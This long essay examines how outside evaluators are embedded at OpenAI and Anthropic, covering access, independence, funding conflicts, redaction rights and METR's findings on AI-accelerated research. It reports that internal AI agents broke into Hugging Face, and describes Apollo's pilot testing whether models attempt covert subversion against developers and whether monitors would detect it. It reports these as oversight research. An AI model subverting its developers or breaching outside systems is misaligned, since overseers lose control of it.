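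Transluce said its access was "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", though better than outside evaluators have generally had. It can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how that affected its conclusions. It hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with deeper access.

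One critic, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees. None had access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

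That restriction matters because employees often know about problems that nobody has written down. As Von Arx put it, "They tell you what you're missing." Slack access is a harder case. Messages there would show evaluators how the company really makes decisions, but they also include personal information and business plans unrelated to safety, and employees might move sensitive discussions elsewhere once they knew outsiders were reading.

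OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can seek formal statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

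This is a reasonable defence of the pilots, which are more than OpenAI had offered before. But it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier, when there were no standards either. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible groups, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise and hopes the pilots will lead to the fuller version.

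### The dismissals at OpenAI

After promising to embed evaluators but before the pilots began, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. All three later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from that commitment.

When OpenAI announced the pilots, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access and are not hired for a specific job. He called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

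OpenAI says it is starting with pilots and will expand them, which addresses the complaint about access but not the dismissals. NPR's November article doesn't give the company's reasons for firing the three, so it doesn't establish whether their dealings with outside evaluators played a part. Korbak knew more than most people about what the investigators had asked for and received, but he also had a personal dispute with the company, which is a reason to check his account against the terms the evaluators published. Transluce's terms support his account on access.

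### Seven choices about how to embed evaluators

Charnock and colleagues try to supply roughly the standards that OpenAI said were missing. They set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle, and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | All of these, as a minimum |
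| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | Combine them, with access equal to that of comparable employees |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously |
| When should they assess? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
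| What should the contract cover? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All of these, agreed before work starts |
| What should the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least quarterly |
| Where should serious concerns go? | No set route, a senior safety employee, an oversight body, or a government body | The senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

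When assessing alignment, evaluators would look ahead as well as examine current models. For instance, they could ask a developer's researchers whether today's alignment techniques will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months, and if not, whether replacements will be ready. The answers would be opinions, but a regulator would probably want to know if the people building the safeguards expect them to fail within a year.

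Charnock and colleagues want developers to give evaluators relevant information by default and to tell them the specific reason for any refusal. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI decides whether to grant a request, and the evaluator can appeal a refusal and make it public.

Evaluators can work inside the company for a fixed period, until their assessment meets criteria set in advance, or continuously. A fixed period lets everyone plan, but it ends on the agreed date even if the evaluator has just found something alarming. If the end depends on criteria, the two sides may disagree about whether the assessment has met them. Evaluators who stay continuously can check that a fix still works after the next change to the system, which short visits can't do.

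Regulators in other industries already keep people on site. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant. Permanent inspection is practical in those industries, but it may not work for AI companies, whose systems change much faster. AI also has far fewer qualified evaluators. METR now has commitments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and organizations that move staff into companies may have fewer people left to test models before release.

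Evaluators who stay at a company for a long time can become too friendly with their hosts. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company should periodically review the findings.

Unannounced visits are standard in nuclear safeguards and food hygiene because a company that knows the date can prepare for the inspection. They work poorly at AI companies, where an evaluator needs vetting, a managed laptop and supervised access before seeing anything useful. Evaluators already working inside the company avoid most of this problem. Where continuous assessment isn't possible yet, Charnock and colleagues would temporarily accept periodic visits of flexible length, with extra visits after serious incidents.

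In the long run, they want evaluators to be able to take serious concerns to a government body if the company's own oversight fails. They acknowledge that this may be difficult to arrange while participation is voluntary, because developers might respond by letting fewer evaluators in.

A developer that invites evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risk that it could avoid by keeping them out. But Charnock and colleagues point to benefits, such as finding a weakness before it causes an incident. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident temporarily slowed its model development and caused great cost and delays to its research. The prospect of such losses gives a developer a selfish reason to let evaluators find problems, though not necessarily to let them tell anyone else.

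Developers also worry about trade secrets, because evaluators on site will overhear things. The usual precautions are company laptops, logs of what evaluators look at, and limits on what they can take away. If evaluators face strong enough restrictions on later employment, they could be a smaller risk than the company's own staff, some of whom can leave directly for a competitor.

Most of the practical experience behind these recommendations comes from the two small projects at Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues knew of no attempt at an embedded assessment of the security controls on internal agents, which is one of the areas they consider essential.

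### Turning access into evidence

An evaluator with all the access on this list might still learn little from it, which is why Brookings objects that access is not evidence. Readers of the final report need to know what the evaluator tested, what would have counted as a bad result, and whether another team would have reached the same conclusion.

Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said at a TechCrunch event in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reported. Repeating a test may also require the model's weights. Repeating tests is a particular problem for embedded work, because outsiders can't easily repeat a test that depended on a company's private systems.

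Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has a design that partly answers the objection. It starts from four safety claims, which Apollo will then try to check:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

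Each claim requires different evidence. For the first, Apollo Research needs checkpoints, training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. For the third, it needs to know what agents did inside the company and which actions the monitors flagged. If OpenAI refuses to provide some of this evidence, readers can see which claim the refusal affects, which is more informative than a general complaint about limited access. Apollo considers its right to explain such limits publicly essential to the agreement.

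The claims also depend on one another. Suppose Apollo finds no subversion in its tests or in the records of internal use. That would be reassuring if the fourth claim held, because Apollo would expect to have noticed the reasoning behind any attempt. It would be much less reassuring if a model could plan an attempt without leaving detectable reasoning.

Three of the four claims are negative, which makes them easier to disprove than to prove. One clear attempt at subversion would refute the third claim, which even thousands of transcripts without one wouldn't prove, especially if OpenAI selected them. At best, Apollo could report how thoroughly it searched, how much of the activity it covered, and how likely it would have been to catch an attempt.

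Testing stated claims also does little to uncover dangers that nobody thought to make a claim about, which supports Korbak's objection to hiring auditors for a specific job. An evaluator with broad access might hear in a meeting about an unexpected problem that an evaluator checking a list might miss. A sensible programme would use the claims to organise the evidence and leave some time and access for things that aren't on the list.

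Researchers at Nightingale share Apollo's doubt that the pilot can reach a definitive finding within OpenAI's limits, as EconoTimes reported on 4 December.

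## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they test?

Independence is one of the things Anthropic looks for in an evaluator. Under the definition it published in October 2026, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. A strict reading would rule out most embedded work, because an evaluator working inside a developer depends on the developer's computers, staff and continued permission to be there.

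Some dependence is unavoidable. Evaluators may need money from a company or access to its models. Their staff may have friends at the company or hope to work there. They may share donors and beliefs with people at the company, or with campaigners who want governments to require more evaluations. A safeguard against one of these ties may not protect against the others.

### Who pays whom

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees can please the developer without lying. It can choose a familiar test over a harsh one, or stop looking for problems once the results seem good enough, and a reader of the final report would probably never notice.

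METR refuses money from AI companies and relies on donations, while Apollo Research charges its clients a fair market price, on the grounds that evaluation should work like other established industries. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo turns down work if the pay depends on the outcome. Outside its contracts, it also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules are sensible, but they can't remove the incentive to please a client in the hope of another contract.

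| Evaluator | Money from developers | Help in kind | Other income |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Model access and free tokens | Donations, including from UK AISI, and a small contract with the EU AI Office |
| Transluce | None for its OpenAI pilot | Computing, devices and workspace for the pilot | Donations and earned revenue |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees, as a general policy | Tools and computing for its OpenAI pilot | Not specified in its policy |
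| Accenture | Direct funding from Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | Its consulting business |

In an undated appeal for donations, Transluce put its earned revenue at about 20% of its funding and said it hoped to grow it into a sustainable business. As that revenue grows, it will matter more who the customers are. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, promises in *We are committed to transparency* to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for commercial developers. This simple safeguard lets readers judge whether an evaluator could afford to lose a client.

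METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI company employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in an online post that such donations were among METR's conflicting incentives. At the time, METR was open to them if they made up less than half of its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. It now refuses all donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction.

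People can profit from a developer without working there. METR's donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that Anthropic listed as an investor in its September 2025 funding round. The tie is remote, and nobody has shown that it affected METR's work, but it illustrates how hard it is to find funding with no connection to AI.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required heavily polluting factories to send its pollution regulator a yearly report from a private auditor, whom each factory chose and paid.

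Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. Over two years they studied 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
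- They sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the readings soon after the audits, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solids such as soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

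Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were more honest at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Emissions also fell at the plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could shut them down.

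The researchers in Gujarat introduced most of the reforms as a package, so their experiment can't show how well a central funding pool would have kept auditors honest without the back-checks.

### What could carry over to AI

The central pool looks like the easiest part to copy, and Anthropic would apparently welcome it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will pay for Accenture's work directly but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Developers could all pay into a fund, and a body they don't control could choose the evaluators. But the plants in Gujarat were legally required to submit audits, whereas a developer could leave a voluntary pool after its first bad report.

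Random assignment is harder because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a specialist in biological weapons can't take over a study of scheming. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, and its auditors measured the same pollutants at all of them. Choosing randomly among qualified teams in the same speciality might still work if there were enough of them. Evaluators could also randomly select which training runs or transcripts to examine, which would make it harder for a developer to steer them towards favourable ones.

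Under OpenAI's current terms, Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Those are reasonable grounds for turning someone away, but they could also serve as an excuse for rejecting a known critic.

Back-checks should work well for some tests of capability. A saved checkpoint stays the same, whereas a factory's emissions can change, so a second team could repeat a sample of the first team's tests on exactly the same model. Back-checks would be much less useful for a judgement about scheming, because the second team could give another opinion but neither team would have a true reading to compare it with. Paying evaluators for accuracy has the same problem.

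The bias probably takes a different form as well. Auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers, and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators do. An AI evaluator trying to please a company could more easily leave out an awkward test or soften its conclusion than falsify a result, and repeating the tests it did run wouldn't reveal either. It would be a mistake to expect the same 80% improvement in AI.

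### Access and acquaintance

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer for access to its models. METR took no money from the companies for its Frontier Risk Report, but it still needed to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator that loses a client can look for another, but only Anthropic can let it study an unreleased Claude model.

A legal right of access would be the strongest protection. Without one, a contract could stop the developer from ending a project early because of an unwelcome finding, and could let the evaluator announce that the developer had withdrawn. Working with several companies also helps. METR has run pilot risk assessments with five, so a quarrel with one wouldn't put it out of business.

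Personal ties are harder to regulate by contract. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Curi also mentions an employee who had recently left Anthropic for METR.

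AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the developers are well suited to testing models. This is true and explains why evaluators have ties to developers, but those ties can still weaken scrutiny without anybody intending to be dishonest. Evaluators may be reluctant to accuse a friend of carelessness in public, or may accept a friend's explanation too quickly.

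Career prospects can also weaken evaluators' independence. Barnes wrote that METR's fundraising limits its recruiting because AI companies' pay is "skyrocketing". If the best-paid jobs open to an evaluator's staff are at the companies it tests, some staff will be reluctant to antagonize those companies.

The usual safeguards are disclosure, recusal and a waiting period before someone moves between an evaluator and a company it tests. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but they have no good way of knowing by how much. Recusal is better for a close relationship such as a marriage.

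### Gyges's case against METR

The most forceful attack on METR's independence is *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which argues that METR is not a meaningful check. It appeared in September 2026, days after Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic and compared them to banking supervisors.

Gyges considers the social ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself by that standard, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

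METR is also much smaller than Anthropic, which employs thousands. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges believes that only a small fraction of them work directly on evaluations. At that size, even a completely independent METR couldn't keep a record of what Anthropic does, let alone check it.

The financial objection has two parts. The first is that METR accepts free tokens, which are the main thing AI companies sell. Gyges doubts that anyone who accepts millions of dollars' worth of tokens is independent, but doesn't suspect METR of reselling them.

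The other part concerns Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Gyges describes as the main funder of nonprofit work on AI. Its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient once funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges says METR appears to have mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

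Finally, Gyges objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, even though it could have signed a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers. Societies let some industries regulate themselves, but the best-known examples are age ratings for films, music and video games, and those industries, unlike the AI industry, don't regularly warn that their products threaten human survival.

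Gyges is right about authority, and METR would presumably agree. Gyges is also mostly right about size. METR found real flaws at Anthropic with just one person, but even six people with ongoing access can't monitor the whole company.

When METR uses a company's free tokens to test that company's model, the arrangement is like a car maker lending a reviewer a car. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and that is a subsidy. The amounts aren't trivial, given that one investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of model time. METR could buy the tokens for its general work, or at least publish the value of what it receives.

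The best reply to Gyges is METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), which covers the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which an evaluator that only wanted to please its host would have left out.

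Two weeks earlier, METR had reviewed another part of Anthropic's report under older terms that gave the company a veto. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR didn't change any conclusions during the publication review.

This is decent evidence that METR's ties don't stop it from publishing bad news, but it doesn't show whether an evaluator without those ties would have found more serious problems. Researchers in Gujarat could answer that question because they had the back-checks. The nearest equivalent here would be a second team, with different friends and funders, reviewing the same private evidence.

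### Evaluators and advocates with the same donors

Shared funding can also tie evaluators to campaigners. Anton Leicht makes this argument in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, which seems to date from around the end of 2024, since it treats OpenAI's o1 as recent. He writes that many prominent evaluators get their money from the same sources as policy organisations that want governments to rely on evaluations, so those organisations are in effect lobbying for the evaluators' funding and jobs.

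Leicht thinks this weakens both groups. Opponents of regulation can portray the advocates as salesmen and dismiss an alarming test result as part of the campaign. His example is Dan Hendrycks, who was involved in drafting SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and also in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. The conflict was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it arguably lost the bill a lot of support in the meantime.

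Funding is concentrated at Epoch AI, which lists about $26 million in grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026, including $22.7 million in October. Coefficient also funds AI policy work. A research group with one very large donor has a reason to avoid disappointing it, just as a paid evaluator has with a client, even if the donor doesn't tell the group what to find.

Leicht also describes a bias towards drama. The media and social networks reward frightening findings about what a new model can do, so evaluators have an incentive to look for them. Developers may not mind, because a model that can plan a cyberattack sounds impressive. Evaluators can therefore exaggerate risks as well as understate them, and rules against taking developers' money protect only against understatement.

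Part of Leicht's prediction has come true. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported AI safety research. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies.

He proposes separating the people who carry out evaluations from those who argue that companies should have to commission them. Evaluators would become more strictly commercial and less mission-driven. Government institutes, civil society groups and others with no stake in the evaluation business would hire them and direct their work.

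If governments and civil society don't buy enough evaluations, commercial evaluators will have to sell them to developers, and the conflict of interest will return. Leicht acknowledges that safety-minded donors made it possible to study long-term risks that the commercial market ignores. A mission can bias evaluators, but it can also make them search harder for dangers that few clients would pay them to find.

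Changing evaluators' legal form wouldn't change what they believe, either. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers a more promising remedy. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for outsiders simply to "verify" that a company is safe. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and nobody can be sure that good scores on alignment benchmarks mean much. Evaluators should therefore publish their evidence rather than ask people to trust their judgement. A sceptic who dislikes their donors could then still check their reasoning.

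### The Forum's five conditions

On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, which develops standards for third-party evaluation, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks frontier companies to accept five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it. No payment or reward should depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps editorial control, and it discloses and mitigates conflicts of interest.
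2. **Different viewpoints.** Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to talk directly to the company's board. Redactions should be temporary and protect only critical interests such as security or privacy.
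4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies should not sue evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will survive one.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and should be able to talk to staff one-on-one.

The signatories want companies and regulators to standardise and enforce conditions like these. They cite AEF-1, the Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions in third-party evaluations, as an example. Early uses include METR's Frontier Risk Report and SecureBio's published principles. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report on the OpenAI pilot to document the conditions it worked under. Documenting conditions this way gives readers a common basis for comparing projects, but it can't make a developer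 offer better terms.

The first condition allows a developer to pay its evaluator, provided the pay doesn't depend on the result and the two have no "other" significant business. Apollo's fees would therefore be acceptable. An evaluator that earned nearly all its income from one developer could arguably meet this condition too, but it would fail the fourth, because it might lose its funding after a harsh report.

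The letter also illustrates Leicht's complaint. Its signatories are asking companies to use more of what evaluators provide, and several of them run or work for evaluators, including Transluce's chief executive and staff at METR and SecureBio. Others work for policy bodies such as GovAI and the Secure AI Project. All of them signed in a personal capacity, and many, including Hinton, don't work for an evaluator. The conditions still seem sensible, but a sceptic could easily point to a conflict of interest.

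### Two hard cases: Accenture and Goodfire

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. Accenture fails the test of having no other significant business with the developer. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients use the models it will assess, and a damning report might lead those clients to ask why Accenture had recommended the models.

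The evaluation fee is a smaller threat to Accenture's independence than its partnership with Anthropic. Even if Anthropic's entire planned investment of about $200 million a year went to Accenture, it would be around 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose the fee much more easily than a small nonprofit could, but losing Anthropic as a partner would cost it far more.

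Accenture could reduce the conflict by keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from its consultants and ensuring that the evaluators' bonuses don't depend on sales of Claude. Anthropic could also have METR repeat a sample of Accenture's work, which would apply the Forum's second condition. Without measures like these, readers should give little weight to a favourable finding from Accenture, though the conflict would make an unfavourable one more credible.

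The arrangement also shows a risk in Leicht's proposal. Accenture is a commercial firm with no obvious attachment to the AI safety movement, much as he recommends. But the developer is its customer, which creates a different and possibly larger conflict of interest.

Goodfire is harder to classify. Anthropic was among the investors when Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025. Anthropic has only a minority stake, but that still gives it a financial interest in a company now working inside its rival, OpenAI. Goodfire could be too harsh on OpenAI, or OpenAI's secrets could reach Anthropic. There is no sign of either, and a public statement of what Anthropic owns and what it can learn would address much of the concern.

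The tie to OpenAI may matter more. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. The refusal suggests its leaders want more than a quick sale. But Goodfire might attract another offer, and its shareholders could gain a great deal by staying on good terms with a potential buyer. The Forum's ban on rewards that depend on findings doesn't clearly cover this, since nobody would make a takeover offer conditional on a test result.

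A contractor can help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, but Goodfire's ties to the company become a problem if OpenAI cites the same work as independent evidence that its models are safe. OpenAI should therefore describe the work as technical help and ask someone else to judge whether the models are safe.

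## Who decides what evaluators may publish?

An evaluator can be independent of a developer and still need its permission to publish. To see confidential information, evaluators sign contracts that limit what they may say about it. An honest report can therefore lack the evidence needed to check it. This happened in November 2026, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

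### What the contracts cover

Editorial control is the power to decide a report's methods, wording and conclusions. A redaction right only lets a developer remove information before publication. For example, companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in its Frontier Risk Report but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The difference matters less when a developer removes a lot, because conclusions are less convincing without their evidence.

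Some contracts let the developer block a conclusion, as OpenAI could with Sol, or a whole report, as Anthropic could with several of METR's reviews. Even an unused veto may affect what an evaluator writes.

Developers may also ask for a delay, usually to fix a security flaw before attackers can read about it. In its November pilots, OpenAI can request delays to publication and redact confidential information. A month's delay does little harm to a report on a saved checkpoint but more to one on how a company currently uses AI, since METR expected its findings on rogue deployments to change substantially within months.

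Evaluators also need the right to say that a developer withheld something. Without it, readers can't distinguish a complete report from one from which the developer removed the worst finding. In May 2026, METR stated that, apart from the redactions disclosed in its report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Lucas Sato said that none of the redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 affected its conclusions. They covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report.

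| METR's report | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Redact its own non-public information | No important redactions beyond those noted in the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | METR changed no conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section (October 2026) | Veto publication | No redactions |
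| AI acceleration at Anthropic (November 2026) | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A report without redactions can still rest on evidence that the public never sees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 general risk report, notes that Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and only summarised the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest.

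### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the clearest case so far of a developer sharing a lot of information with an evaluator but withholding most of it from the public. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

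*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and was not given the chance.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. Most, but not all, of the METR team agreed with this estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

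The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

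Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. With only the public models, a sceptic could still argue for it. METR knew when most Anthropic employees first got access to each unreleased model, so it could place these models on the same timeline as the public ones.

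METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration.

Another researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they could try far more of them. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right, since faster coding doesn't shorten a training run or make an idea good. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training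 on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

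The missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A reader who suspects that a shortage of computing power or good ideas will soon slow progress can't tell whether METR considered that possibility properly.

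METR said the redactions left the public relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". That reliance matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about it. Another competent team might well have reached a different figure.

This comes close to what Shlegeris calls evidence-laundering, except that METR disclosed which kinds of evidence it relied on. It could not always be precise, because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide.

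Bot Mutiny also reports what METR disclosed about the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period or earlier and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. That gives an evaluator a reason to complain less than it should, and readers cannot tell how much METR held back.

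### Two versions of the August report

On the same day, METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found that the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold. METR had a private version of the report, so it could compare what Anthropic wrote for the public with what Anthropic wrote for its own use.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers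 more than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate. But a reader could reasonably have taken "not yet" to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. That uncertainty was the important omission, and it would have been of little use to a competitor.

This factor of two also differs from the one in METR's main assessment. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains. METR compared Anthropic's recent rate of progress with its earlier rate, whatever the cause of the change. If the rate doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. The two figures are therefore close, but METR's doesn't prove that Anthropic's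 was wrong.

In 2025, Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its sabotage report, so METR could compare them. An evaluator that sees only the public version can check its argument, but can't tell whether the developer privately believes something more worrying.

### OpenAI's terms for Apollo and Transluce

OpenAI's pilots began later, so nobody yet knows how much it will redact. The terms protect explanations of limited access better than they protect findings. Apollo and Transluce can say publicly how OpenAI's limits on access affected their work.

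Employees' informal remarks are a separate problem. An engineer might tell an evaluator over lunch that a monitor often fails, but be wrong or be describing last month's version. OpenAI's answer is formal attestation, in which the evaluator asks the company for an official statement about what it heard. A confirmed statement is better evidence than a remark because the company has to stand behind it. But the company can also soften or deny the remark, and employees may speak less freely if a conversation could lead to a formal inquiry. A fair arrangement would let the evaluator report that it had asked for a statement and not received one.

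OpenAI's terms also prohibit publishing results about internal-only models. This could seriously limit what Transluce can publish, since at least one of the models it will study is internal-only. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal models too.

METR's work at Anthropic shows what such a bar could keep from the public. Anthropic removed a great deal but let METR use the benchmark scores of unreleased models in its public analysis. Without those scores, the evidence that progress had sped up would have been much weaker. An evaluator at OpenAI could find an equally important trend and have to leave it out of its public analysis.

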